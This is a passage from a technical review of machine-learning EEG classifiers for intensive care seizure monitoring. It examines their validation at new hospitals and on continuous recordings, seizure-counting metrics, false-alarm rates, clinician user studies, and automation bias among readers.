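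These figures cover only the segments whose label more of the four specialists accepted than rejected. Jing and colleagues kept 191 of 200 GPD segments and 177 of 200 LPD segments, but only 134 for GRDA and 104 for LRDA. Nearly half of the LRDA segments were therefore excluded, and one specialist rejected 73% of the segments for a single pattern. This selection is reasonable for studying whether readers measure a pattern alike, but in clinical use GROND would also receive the doubtful segments.

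The specialists' close agreement may be partly due to the software they used. It showed reviewers of rhythmic segments a suggested frequency, which they could confirm or change, and people tend to stay near a number they have already seen. In an older set of recordings from 38 patients, three of the four raters counted the waves by eye, and experts agreed less on frequency (0.50 for LPD, 0.47 for GPD, 0.64 for LRDA and 0.84 for GRDA). GROND's agreement with the experts was similar or better for every pattern (0.57, 0.43, 0.74 and 0.88, in the same order), but for GPD it agreed closely with two raters (0.83 and 0.85) and not at all with the other two (0.06 and −0.07). Jing and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of counting by eye.

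The result for the side of LRDA doesn't come from a clean held-out test. GROND originally chose the hemisphere with the larger waves, and it did significantly worse than the experts on these segments. Jing and colleagues then added an override based on how regular the rhythm is on each side, and the improved figure in the table comes from the same segments. They also tuned the frequency settings for rhythmic activity partly on the LRDA test segments, though when they repeated the tuning on half of the patients, the settings worked equally well on the other half.

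They also report that when GROND and the original label for a periodic pattern differed by more than 0.5 Hz, a review found GROND to be right in 94% of cases. The reviewer was the specialist who had made most of the original labels, so an independent review would be more convincing.

Experts agree poorly on how much of the head a pattern covers. Their intraclass correlation was 0.373 for rhythmic activity, almost the same as GROND's 0.371, and zero for GPD. Jing and colleagues therefore recommend mapping the voltage at each discharge instead of estimating the area verbally, but they have checked the maps only by eye. GROND can also flag periodic discharges that run independently in the two hemispheres, a pattern the six labels omit. The test of this ability included ten confirmed cases.

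All of GROND's data come from a single institution, and GROND gives one answer for each feature with no indication of confidence. Jing and colleagues intend it to produce a draft that a specialist accepts, edits or rejects. They advise checking frequencies near 2.5 Hz by eye, because a small error there could change the classification from periodic discharges to seizure or the reverse.

In practice, GROND would receive its labels from a classifier. Jing and colleagues plan to use Morgoth, their newer classifier, and report that it exceeds the agreement between experts at separating the six labels. A program can exceed that agreement by reliably giving the most popular answer, so Morgoth could be either slightly or much better than SPaRCNet. They have not yet tested Morgoth and GROND together. If Morgoth labels a run of LRDA as LPD, GROND will look for discharges that aren't there and report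 a frequency for them.

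## Tests in new hospitals and on continuous recordings

Developers trained SPaRCNet, VIPEEGNet and the 2024 contest entries on recordings from Massachusetts General Hospital and tested them on other patients from the same hospital. Moving a classifier to a new hospital changes the patients, the equipment and the experts who supply the reference labels. On continuous recordings, a classifier has to process every minute of the day, including periods with loose electrodes, instead of segments that researchers selected.

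### ProtoPMed-EEG at a second Boston hospital

ProtoPMed-EEG is a classifier built on SPaRCNet's trained layers that shows the user similar, already labelled segments beside each answer. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* reports a test on 1,500 segments, labelled by ten experts, from 327 intensive care patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. The average AUROC fell from 0.91 on the original test set to 0.85, and the average AUPRC fell from 0.74 to 0.61.

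The mix of patterns could explain the whole fall in AUROC. "Other" made up 60% of the Brigham segments but only 22% of the original data, and it is the label that ProtoPMed-EEG separates least well. On the original test set its AUROC was 0.80 for "other" and averaged about 0.936 for the five named patterns. The developers' overall average weights each label by its number of segments. With the Brigham weights, the original figures give

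0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.936 ≈ 0.85

The average would therefore have dropped to 0.85 even if ProtoPMed-EEG had separated every label from the rest as well as before, but only if the published average comes from the segments as collected. An appendix describes resampling the Brigham segments until their mix matched the original test set. If the published average comes from the resampled data, the mix cannot explain the fall, and the cause must be the raters, the equipment or the patients.

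The same calculation doesn't work for AUPRC, because each label's AUPRC depends on how common the label is. Increasing the share of "other" from 22% to 60% would raise the AUPRC for "other" and lower it for most of the remaining patterns.

Ten raters labelled the Brigham segments and 124 labelled the original data, but the two panels probably had similar voting habits. At least six of the people credited with labelling the Brigham segments had also helped to create the original dataset. Labels from a panel with no connection to the first would be a harder test.

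Nobody tested the effect of equipment separately. The two hospitals belong to the same health system and may well share recording practices. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to record the same patients on two systems, or at least have one panel label recordings from both hospitals and compare segments with the same pattern and a similar level of agreement.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. For the original test set, the developers calculated confidence intervals both by resampling segments and by resampling whole patients. The interval for LRDA's AUPRC was 0.75 to 0.77 with segments and 0.59 to 0.85 with patients, because each patient contributes many similar segments. For the overall AUPRC, the patient-level interval was 0.68 to 0.79. The Brigham test had 327 patients, compared with 761 in the original, so its patient-level interval for the overall AUPRC would be about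 one and a half times as wide, or roughly 0.53 to 0.69. The fall is probably real, but it could be small or large.

Seizures have almost no influence on these averages. If they were as rare at Brigham as in the original test set (1.5% of segments), the Brigham data included only about 22 seizure segments. On the original test set, ProtoPMed-EEG had an AUPRC of 0.25 for seizure despite an AUROC of 0.87, and SPaRCNet had an AUPRC of 0.19 despite an AUROC of 0.86.

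### SCORE-AI and the value of several test sets

SCORE-AI, a program that reads routine EEGs, has had a better-designed validation. *Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how its developers trained it on 30,493 recordings annotated by 17 experts. It separates normal from abnormal recordings, and sorts the abnormal ones by whether they contain epileptiform activity and whether the abnormality is confined to one area. Besides the EEG, it uses the patient's age and sex, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy*. The developers then tested it on three separate sets of recordings:

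| Test set | Reference standard | What the set is good for |
|---|---|---|
| 100 EEGs from several centres | 11 experts | Comparing the program with many readers, on recordings from different hospitals |
| 9,785 EEGs from one centre | 14 experts | Estimating accuracy on a large number of ordinary recordings |
| 60 EEGs | The patients' typical attacks, recorded on video-EEG | Finding mistakes that expert readers share |

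SCORE-AI's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the types of abnormality. The 60-EEG set is the most unusual because its reference doesn't come from anyone's reading of the EEG under test. SCORE-AI was 88.3% accurate on this set (95% CI 79.2 to 94.9%).

The review *Rewiring the brain* reports a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity (the share of non-cases left unflagged) of 90% for SCORE-AI, compared with 93.3% and 73.3% for a consensus of three experts. The review attributes these figures to the multicentre set, but they match the 60-EEG set exactly if half of those patients had epilepsy. In that case, SCORE-AI missed four of 30 patients with epilepsy and wrongly flagged three of the other 30, while the experts missed two and wrongly flagged eight. These counts are too small to rank SCORE-AI against the experts with confidence.

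Older programs can do badly on unfamiliar recordings. The Hospitalist reports that three previously published models had specificities of only 3% to 63% on the 60-EEG set. Two of them had sensitivities of 96.7% and 100%, which a program can achieve by flagging nearly everyone.

Mansilla and colleagues later tested SCORE-AI on EEGs from 104 patients in different regions, recorded on varied equipment. According to MDedge's *AI Matches Expert Interpretation of Routine EEGs*, it agreed with the reference in 92% of cases, compared with 94% for human experts. Half the recordings were normal, leaving about 13 for each of the four types of abnormality. Daniel Friedman, an epileptologist at New York University who commented on the study, noted that the recordings came from specialty centres with high technical standards, so the program's accuracy on poorer recordings is unknown.

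SCORE-AI's results can't be carried over to intensive care, because its developers excluded critically ill patients, routine EEGs seldom capture a seizure, and "seizure" isn't one of its output categories. Its test is relevant here for its design, which included several hospitals, a large panel and a reference that doesn't depend on votes. The six-pattern classifiers have had no comparable test.

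### Does a foundation model recognise the disease or the dataset?

One proposed remedy for poor transfer is a foundation model, a large network that learns from thousands of hours of EEG, mostly without labels, often by filling in missing pieces of the signal. Developers then train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's output for a particular task. They hope that a network trained on data from many hospitals will depend less on the quirks of any one. REVE, the largest foundation model discussed here, learned from over 60,000 hours of EEG from about 25,000 people.

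Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested five of these models with negative controls, which are analyses designed to rule out other explanations for a good score. In one control, Zare trained a probe to tell whether a recording came from an online dataset of 88 people or from a set of 1,187 recordings from a hospital in Seoul. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five models. It stayed at 1.000 when Zare reduced the output to 50 numbers, and fell to about 0.5 when Zare shuffled the labels.

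The models' output therefore contains enough information to identify the dataset perfectly. This is a problem when researchers pool data from several hospitals. If 30% of the segments from one hospital are seizures and only 1% from another, a classifier can score well just by recognising the hospital, and it will fail at a third hospital. Zare's result doesn't show that any classifier has done this. It also doesn't show which differences make the datasets identifiable, because the two collections differ in country, equipment, processing and the patients' diagnoses.

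Zare also compared the models with handcrafted features, simple measurements such as the strength of the signal in each frequency band. On the Seoul recordings, which were used to separate normal ageing, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, the handcrafted features reached an AUROC of 0.734, while the five models scored between 0.527 and 0.677. A copy of REVE with random weights scored higher than the trained one (0.667 against 0.570).

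This is limited evidence about seizure classifiers because the task was dementia classification. Each probe was also trained and tested within the Seoul cohort, so no classifier trained at one hospital was tested at another. The models may have been at a disadvantage too, because they received the Seoul signals in volts, without the rescaling that Zare applied to the other datasets.

Zare's seizure test used recordings from 23 children with epilepsy, each held out in turn. Models had to separate four-second pieces of seizure from seizure-free pieces of the same recordings. REVE reached 0.793, compared with 0.691 for the version with random weights, so its earlier training helped. REVE's lead over the best handcrafted comparison, which reached 0.739, was 5.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 11.2, so it could be due to chance. Another model, BIOT, scored 0.875, but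 its training data had included this collection. BIOT was also trained on the IIIC Seizure dataset, so anyone testing it on the six patterns would first need to check for overlap.

Foundation models did better in intensive care when researchers retrained them for the task. In *Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models for Event-Based Burst-Suppression Detection in ICU*, Vasta, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2026) used recordings of about an hour each from 25 deeply sedated patients in Zurich to test how well models find the bursts in burst suppression, a pattern that clinicians use to adjust sedation. The foundation model REVE had an F1 score of 0.868 for finding bursts. The simplest method, which flagged a burst whenever the signal's variability crossed a threshold, had 0.812, and EEGNet, a small network trained from scratch, had 0.720.

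REVE scored 0.868 only after Vasta and colleagues adjusted all of its weights on other patients from the same unit. When they kept the weights fixed and trained only the final classifier, it scored 0.791, slightly below the simple threshold. This fits Zare's finding that frozen models have little or no advantage over simple methods. A hospital would therefore probably need some labelled recordings of its own to benefit from a foundation model, though it may need fewer than it would to train a model from scratch. With a quarter of the training data, about five hours of EEG, pretrained REVE scored 0.723 higher than a version that started from random weights. With all the data, the difference was 0.037.

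The differences between methods are small compared with the variation between patients (the standard deviation for REVE was 0.167), and all 25 patients came from one unit.

### Newborns and smaller sets of electrodes

An adult classifier shouldn't be used on newborns without separate validation. During sleep, a healthy newborn's EEG can alternate between bursts of activity and quieter stretches, a pattern that would suggest serious brain dysfunction in an adult. Developers of neonatal detectors therefore train on newborns' recordings, and SCORE-AI's developers excluded infants up to three months old.

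With fewer electrodes, some of the evidence never reaches the classifier. Even the standard set has gaps in coverage. *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (Moutonnet, White and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1982 study that added two electrodes low over the temples. Of 98 epileptiform abnormalities, 43 were strongest at one of the added electrodes. A headband that leaves out the top of the head will miss or weaken patterns there. The six channels in the Zurich study were probably adequate for burst suppression, which usually involves the whole brain, but they might miss LPDs confined to one area.

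A classifier like SPaRCNet also needs 16 channels in a fixed order, so developers have to retrain it or fill in the missing channels before using it on headband recordings. *From prehospital care to the emergency department*, a review of rapid-response EEG, cautions that SCORE-AI's results with a full set of electrodes don't establish its accuracy with fewer.

### Counting seizures instead of segments

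Most of the results so far come from scoring each segment separately. Someone monitoring a patient usually wants to know how many seizures a program finds and how many false alarms it raises, and scoring on those measures can rank programs differently. In the Zurich study, EEGNet had a higher F1 score than the simple threshold when Vasta and colleagues scored each second of the recording (0.572 against 0.508), but a lower one when they scored whole bursts (0.720 against 0.812). The burst times were approximate, because experts had marked only each burst's centre and the researchers set every burst's length to 3.5 seconds.

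Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024), in *SzCORE*, propose a standard way to count seizures as events. SzCORE stands for Seizure Community Open-source Research Evaluation, and it comes with free scoring software. A program detects a seizure if any part of its flagged period overlaps the period that experts marked, however briefly. The default rules are:

- flags up to 30 seconds before the marked start or 60 seconds after the marked end still count;
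- events less than 90 seconds apart merge into one;
- events longer than five minutes split into separate events of at most five minutes.

Suppose experts mark a seizure from 10:00:00 to 10:01:00, and a program flags 10:00:50 to 10:01:30 and then 10:02:00 to 10:02:20. Scored second by second, the program found 10 of the 60 seconds of seizure and wrongly flagged 50 other seconds, so its sensitivity and precision (positive predictive value) are both 17%. Under the event rules, the two flags merge into one correct detection with no false alarm.

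The generous tolerance makes sense because experts disagree about exactly when a seizure starts and stops. Dan and colleagues still call their values "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic" and invite users to change them to suit their own purposes. They recommend reporting both kinds of score.

SzCORE reports sensitivity, precision, their combined F1 score and the number of false alarms per day. It leaves out specificity and accuracy, which are misleading when seizures are rare. *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting* (Kerr, McFarlane and Figueiredo Pucci, 2024) gives the example of a patient with ten minutes of seizure in a day. A program that never flags anything would be right for 1,430 of the day's 1,440 minutes, an accuracy of 99.3%.

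### The open challenge on continuous recordings

*Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) used these rules to compare 28 algorithms on recordings that none of the developers had seen. The recordings totalled 4,360 hours from 65 patients at the Danish Epilepsy Centre. Three neurophysiologists marked 398 seizures independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Developers submitted finished programs, which the organisers ran themselves, so nobody could tune a program to the test data.

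The winner, Sz Transformer, found 37% of the seizures, and 29% of its detections were correct. These are averages of each patient's score. Other programs found more seizures but raised many more false alarms:

| Algorithm | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 score | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer | 37% | 29% | 32% | 1.34 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 21% | 30% | 14 |
| HySEIZa v2 | 72% | 8% | 14% | 29 |
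| SeizFormer | 77% | 2% | 4% | 83 |
| STORM | 99% | 1% | 2% | 290 |

STORM's result is probably close to what flagging everything would give. The rules split long events into five-minute pieces, so a program that flagged an entire day would produce 288 events.

The algorithms scored much lower than their developers had expected. DeepSOZ-HEM's developers had reported an F1 score of 68% on data they chose, but it scored 30% here. Random Forest fell from 80% to 5%. The developers had used different scoring methods as well as different data, so the drops can't be attributed to the new hospital alone.

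Dan and colleagues also ran the open-source entries on other datasets with the same scoring, which helps to separate the two causes. One algorithm, eventNet, scored 53% on a public collection of selected recordings, but 22% on continuous recordings from a Belgian hospital and 14% on the Danish ones. Selection also affects how the algorithms rank. They ranked similarly on the Belgian and Danish recordings (a rank correlation of 0.82), but the correlation with the Danish ranking was only 0.54 on a public collection cut down to the periods around events. A developer who chose the best algorithm on selected recordings might therefore choose the wrong one for continuous monitoring.

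The failures were concentrated in particular patients. In 15 of the 65 patients, none of the top five algorithms detected a single seizure correctly. HySEIZa v1 had a lower average F1 score than the winner but the best average rank across patients, though the difference between the two algorithms was not statistically significant. Short seizures were also harder to detect. The median length was 48 seconds for seizures that fewer than a quarter of the algorithms found, compared with 118 seconds for those that more than three quarters found.

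False alarms varied much more from one algorithm to another. For 91% of them, fewer than a quarter of the algorithms flagged the same moment. Requiring several algorithms to agree should therefore remove many false alarms, but it would also remove some seizures that only a few algorithms detect.

These results come from an epilepsy monitoring unit, where doctors record patients with known or suspected epilepsy to capture their seizures. Every patient in the test had at least one seizure visible on EEG. Patients in these units move, talk and chew, which produces muscle artefact, whereas comatose patients in intensive care mostly lie still. But intensive care patients have far more periodic discharges, which classifiers easily confuse with seizures. The two settings differ so much that the challenge's false-alarm rates can't be applied to intensive care. No test of the six-pattern classifiers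 has used continuous intensive care recordings on this scale.

### How long a program takes to notice

SzCORE doesn't measure detection delay, the time from the start of a seizure to the alarm, so a program that flags only the last second of a seizure scores the same as one that flags only the first.

A classifier's design sets a minimum delay before an alarm. One that labels the middle ten seconds of a 50-second window can't label the first ten seconds of a seizure until 30 seconds after onset. If the software also waits for three flagged segments in a row to avoid false alarms, the alarm can't sound until 50 seconds after onset. The hard seizures in the Danish recordings had a median length of 48 seconds, so about half of them would already be over. A classifier like SPaRCNet, which reads only the ten seconds it labels, could raise the same alarm after 30 seconds, but it wouldn't use the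 EEG on either side.

How much a late alarm matters depends on where the program is used. Staff in an epilepsy monitoring unit may want to reach the patient during the seizure. In intensive care, where an expert may read the recording only twice a day, an alarm that is a minute late still comes hours before the next reading.

Average delay can be misleading because it covers only the seizures that a program detects. A program that misses all the difficult ones may have a shorter average delay than one that finds them late. Degano and colleagues avoided this problem in Geneva by reporting the share of all seizures that the program had flagged by a given time.

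### Flags in a day

A day contains 86,400 seconds, or 8,640 ten-second segments. In a patient with no seizures, every flag is false:

- at a false-positive rate of 7%, there are 8,640 × 0.07 ≈ 605 false flags a day, or one every two and a half minutes;
- at 0.1%, there are 8,640 × 0.001 ≈ 9.

The 7% false positive rate is the experts' average for seizures on SPaRCNet's test segments, where their average sensitivity was 52%. SPaRCNet beat about half of the experts, so its rates at a similar threshold are probably close to these. If seizures take up 1.5% of the day, the same share as in the test segments, about one flag in ten would be a seizure (67 of 663). This would fall to one in 20 if the day included only ten minutes of seizure, and rise to about two in three if seizures took up 20% of the day.

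The earlier model of readers' thresholds, with one bell curve for seizure segments and one for the rest, can estimate what a stricter threshold would achieve. A sensitivity of 52% at a false-positive rate of 7% places the two centres 1.53 standard deviations apart. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86, which is exactly SPaRCNet's published figure for seizures. Moving the threshold along this curve, with seizures in 1.5% of segments, gives:

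| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Correct flags per day | False flags per day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 52% | 67 | 596 | 10% |
| 1% | 21% | 27 | 85 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 8 | 9 | 47% |

A classifier of this quality must therefore miss 94% of the seizure segments to keep false flags to nine a day. It might still catch many whole seizures, since a long seizure gives it many chances to raise a flag. But to be a good alarm, it would have to separate seizures from other patterns more clearly, because a better threshold alone won't be enough.

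Seizure burden is less sensitive to scattered errors than individual flags are. In an hour without seizures, a reader with a 7% false-positive rate flags about 7% of segments, well below the 20% that the ACNS requires for status epilepticus. But an hour that is exactly 20% seizure would produce a reading of only

0.20 × 0.52 + 0.80 × 0.07 = 0.16

The average reading would not reach 20% until the true burden reached about 29%. A hospital could correct for this if it measured the program's sensitivity and false-positive rate in its own patients.

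These calculations treat segments as separate, but neighbouring segments resemble each other, so errors come in runs. If the 605 false flags came in runs of eight, the average number of segments over which SPaRCNet's developers spread a label, there would be about 76 false alarms a day. If the flags were scattered at random, SzCORE's merging rule would still leave about 315 a day.

Waiting for several flags in a row, the usual remedy, also works less well when errors come in runs. If errors were independent, three consecutive false flags would occur about three times a day at a 7% rate (8,640 ten-second segments × 0.07³). But a classifier that mistakes fast periodic discharges for a seizure will probably make the same mistake ten seconds later, so the real number would be much higher.

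The 7% rate may be too high for ordinary recordings, which contain fewer seizure-like patterns than SPaRCNet's test set. But artefact could raise the rate, since a day's recording includes hours of chewing, nursing care and failing electrodes that a selected test set may underrepresent. Some "false" flags are segments that a large minority of experts would call seizures, and a clinician might want to see those.

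## Clinicians reading with a classifier, and how to supervise it

A classifier that misses seizures or raises false flags can still be useful if the person reviewing its output catches the mistakes. Few experiments have tested whether EEG readers catch them. The main one on the six patterns used ProtoPMed-EEG, which was built on SPaRCNet's trained layers and designed to let clinicians check how it reached an answer.

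### An answer built from stored examples

ProtoPMed-EEG splits 50 seconds of EEG into five ten-second pieces, runs SPaRCNet's layers on each, and joins the results into a list of 1,275 numbers. It then compares this list with those of 45 stored EEG samples, called prototypes (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*). Thirty prototypes are examples of a single label, five for each of the six labels. The other 15 lie between two labels, such as seizure and LPD, with one for every possible pair.

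The preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, gives the calculation:

1. The program scores the similarity between the new sample and each prototype as 64 times the cosine of the angle between their lists. Identical lists score 64 and unrelated ones score 0.
2. It multiplies each similarity by the prototype's affinity for each label. Affinities start at 1 for the prototype's own label (or both of its labels) and at −1 for the rest, and training then adjusts them.
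3. It adds up the products for each label, and a softmax turns the six totals into probabilities.

With the starting affinities, a close match to an LPD prototype raises the total for LPD and lowers the other five. A close match to a prototype between seizure and LPD raises both totals equally, so it makes the other four labels less likely without favouring either seizure or LPD.

The prototypes are real recordings. Training can turn a prototype into any list of numbers, but the program periodically replaces it with the list for the nearest sample in a pool of 10,641, each labelled by at least 20 experts. The display can therefore show actual EEG and how the experts voted on it. For each of the three closest prototypes, the user sees the waveform, a ten-minute spectrogram, the similarity, the affinity and the points it added to the score. Another setting shows the closest prototype for each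 of the three highest-scoring labels, which is probably more helpful for a doubtful segment because the user can see what the alternatives look like.

The explanation matches the model's reasoning in the last steps, where the displayed numbers produce the answer. Barnett and colleagues say the match is perfect, but the 1,275 numbers come out of SPaRCNet's layers, which nobody can read in the same way. A user can see that the program treats two samples as similar, but not whether that is because of the spacing of the discharges, their size or an artefact in both samples. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the clinician has to infer the reason.

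They also suggest that the in-between prototypes could guide treatment. Faster LPDs tend to match the prototypes between seizure and LPD, so a clinician might reserve anaesthetic drips for patients whose EEG matches those. The user study did not test this.

### Eight users and 100 segments

Barnett and colleagues invited 13 people, of whom ten finished the first session and eight finished both. The eight included a nurse, an EEG technician, and trainee and fully trained doctors in fields from neurology to dermatology. None had completed a fellowship in clinical neurophysiology. After basic training, each user labelled the same 100 segments twice, two weeks apart and in a different order, once with the program's help and once without. The session with help was randomly assigned, and users received no feedback on their answers.

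| User | Session with help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | 41% | 80% |
| 2 | Second | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | Second | 47% | 65% |
| 4 | First | 48% | 82% |
| 5 | Second | 48% | 75% |
| 6 | First | 44% | 59% |
| 7 | First | 56% | 67% |
| 8 | Second | 52% | 79% |
| Average | | 47% | 71% |

Practice explains little of the improvement. The five users who had help in the second session gained 27 percentage points on average, and the three who had it in the first gained 20. If practice added the same amount to everyone's second session, help added about 23 points and practice added three to four. The statistical evidence for the smallest individual gain, user 7's, is weak (one-sided p = 0.043).

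The size of the gain probably doesn't carry over to a hospital ward. The researchers chose segments on which the experts largely agreed, where a program trained on expert votes is most likely to be right. They also balanced the six labels, so about one segment in six was a seizure, compared with 1.5% in SPaRCNet's test set. The users therefore received better advice and saw far more seizures than they would in practice.

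The study has no arm with deliberately wrong advice from the program, and none with labels but no explanations. The explanations may not have mattered much, because users could ignore them. The study's interface was simpler than the full display, with one comparable prototype beside a bar chart of the six probabilities, and a user could skip the prototype and pick the tallest bar. One user found the probabilities useful, and another thought the program was weakest at finding a comparable EEG.

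Barnett and colleagues compared users' accuracy with and without the program's help, but not with the accuracy of the program's top label. If that label was right on, say, 85 of the 100 segments, the users would have done better by accepting it every time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that only 36 of 67 diagnostic studies comparing people with and without AI also reported how the AI did alone.

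Agreement between users also rose, from 47% to 62% (kappa from 0.35 to 0.54). People who follow the same program will agree more often even when it is wrong, so the increase isn't independent evidence of better reading.

The help also made users slower, averaging 32 seconds per segment with it and 25 seconds without, though times varied widely (standard deviations of 33 and 39 seconds). The delay is acceptable for a few difficult segments, but a tool of this kind won't shorten the review of a day's recording.

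### Reviewing hours in minutes

To save time, SPaRCNet's developers had an expert review groups of similar segments instead of paging through the recording from start to finish. In a preliminary test by Jing and colleagues, twelve hours of EEG took about two minutes to review. If the program had grouped a brief seizure with the periodic discharges around it, a single decision would have mislabelled the seizure. The test did not measure how often this happened.

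NeuroTrend, a commercial program, marks rhythmic and periodic patterns along a timeline, with their frequencies and other measures below, and the reader opens the raw EEG wherever something looks suspicious. *Automated Long-Term EEG Review* describes a test with four board-certified reviewers who were new to the software and had two hours of training. They read 76 six-hour recordings from 20 intensive care patients, six of whom had no rhythmic or periodic patterns. To set the reference standard, two neurophysiologists read all the recordings in the ordinary way with no time limit. They disagreed on about 30% of the recordings, and a third settled the disagreements.

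The reviewers had five minutes per recording, with a maximum of seven. The last column gives agreement with the reference, measured by Gwet's AC1, a statistic related to kappa.

| Reviewer | Minutes per recording | Sensitivity, seizure patterns | Specificity, seizure patterns | AC1, seizure patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 92.1% | 78.9% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 89.5% | 89.5% | 0.79 |
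| 4 | 3.8 | 97.4% | 68.4% | 0.66 |

These percentages fit a split of 38 recordings with seizure patterns and 38 without. In that case, reviewer 2 missed 12 of the 38 and wrongly flagged three, while reviewer 4 missed one and wrongly flagged 12. The two seem to have used different thresholds, and the software evidently did not make their readings converge. Agreement among all four reviewers was only moderate for seizure patterns (0.57) and for rhythmic and periodic patterns (0.54), but almost perfect for burst suppression (0.86).

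No reviewer read the recordings without NeuroTrend, so the study can't show whether the software made them more accurate or less. It is also weak evidence of time saved, because the time limit would have ended any reading within seven minutes. The reviewers and the neurophysiologists who set the reference co-authored the paper, and their group developed the software.

Nurses may be able to use such a display too. In an earlier NeuroTrend study with intensive care nurses, agreement was almost perfect for rhythmic delta activity and burst suppression, and substantial for seizures and periodic discharges. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment with more radical compression, in which a program turned about an hour of newborns' EEG into five seconds of audio. Listeners detected the presence of seizures about as accurately as experienced neurophysiologists who read the full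 recording.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

No published experiment seems to have given EEG readers deliberately wrong machine labels. The closest EEG research is about the patient's history, which can also sway a reader. According to *History Bias in the Interpretation of EEG by Experts*, the ACNS recommends describing a routine EEG objectively before relating it to the reason for the test, but surveys show that readers don't always do this.

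The best evidence comes from mammography, where, as in EEG, readers search for rare abnormalities. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers an eye-tracking study, published in July 2026, of ten readers and 60 cases. In the 14 cases where the program missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the program and 39% with it. With the program on, their gaze also rested on the images slightly less often and for slightly less time. In 14 healthy cases where the program raised a false alarm, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers were not simply accepting its marks. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same work.

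The unaided session always came first, six weeks before the aided one, so the order could explain some of the change. But a drop of 32 points is large, and it suggests that a missing flag may do more harm than a false one. On an EEG display, the equivalent would be a reader scrolling past a stretch of the timeline because the program marked nothing there.

Experience only partly protects readers from automation bias. The RSNA (2023), the North American radiology society, summarised an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

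Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved performance overall, but in 7% of cases it led experts to abandon a correct first estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. A later account of the experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), links professional experience to less dependence on the AI, and confidence during the assisted reading to greater dependence. The 7% can't be compared directly with the mammography figures, since the tasks and measures differ.

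Automation bias can persist even when a program clearly helps overall. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which AI raised 40 clinicians' accuracy on knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%, but almost half of the remaining mistakes came from following the AI.

Explanations may help readers resist wrong advice. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the advice was deliberately wrong, they showed automation bias in 36.1% of cases without an explanation and in about 17% with maps highlighting the areas that had influenced the program. The ProtoPMed-EEG study did not make this comparison, although a highlighted area of an image is a different kind of explanation from a similar EEG. In *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) found that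 experts preferred a related program's visual explanations for isolated spikes to those of existing methods. Readers can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them spot a wrong answer, so that benefit would need a separate test.

EEG readers may be more easily swayed by a program than radiologists are, because they disagree with one another so often. A reader who knows that colleagues would split on a segment has less reason to trust their own view over the program's.

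### Keeping the skill to check

Supervision also depends on people who can read EEG without the program. Nascimento and Westover (2026) argue in *The indispensable human factor in EEG-based artificial intelligence* that human readers remain vital for training new readers and preserving expertise as automation spreads. This is the opinion of two specialists, one of them a senior author of the SPaRCNet work, and there is little evidence on whether EEG readers lose skill as they use automation.

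In the ProtoPMed-EEG study, all seven users who answered the survey felt that they had become better at identifying patterns after the session with the program's help. But the three who used the program first later averaged 49% without it, compared with 46% for the five who had not yet used it. With so few people, a three-point gap could be due to chance. Any learning was small compared with the 24-point gain from having the program on screen. Measuring lost skill would require testing readers without the program before and after months of daily use.

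### Reviewing everything, or only what the program flags

In the most cautious arrangement, an expert reads the whole recording and uses the program as a second opinion. Automation bias then does more harm the more seizures the program misses. Suppose that readers accept every correct flag, and that they find 71% of the seizures the program misses if they search as carefully as they would alone, but only 39% if they relax, as in the mammography study. If the program finds 90% of seizures, the reader and program together find 97% when the reader searches carefully and 94% when the reader relaxes. If the program finds 58%, as VIPEEGNet did on the segments with many votes, they find 88% and 74%, respectively.

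Hiding the program's output until the reader has recorded an answer might reduce the bias, and it follows the same logic as describing an EEG before looking at the patient's history. But it saves no reading time. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real-Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* (2026), a technologist may spend up to two hours on a 24-hour recording, and a physician then needs about 15 minutes to finalise the report.

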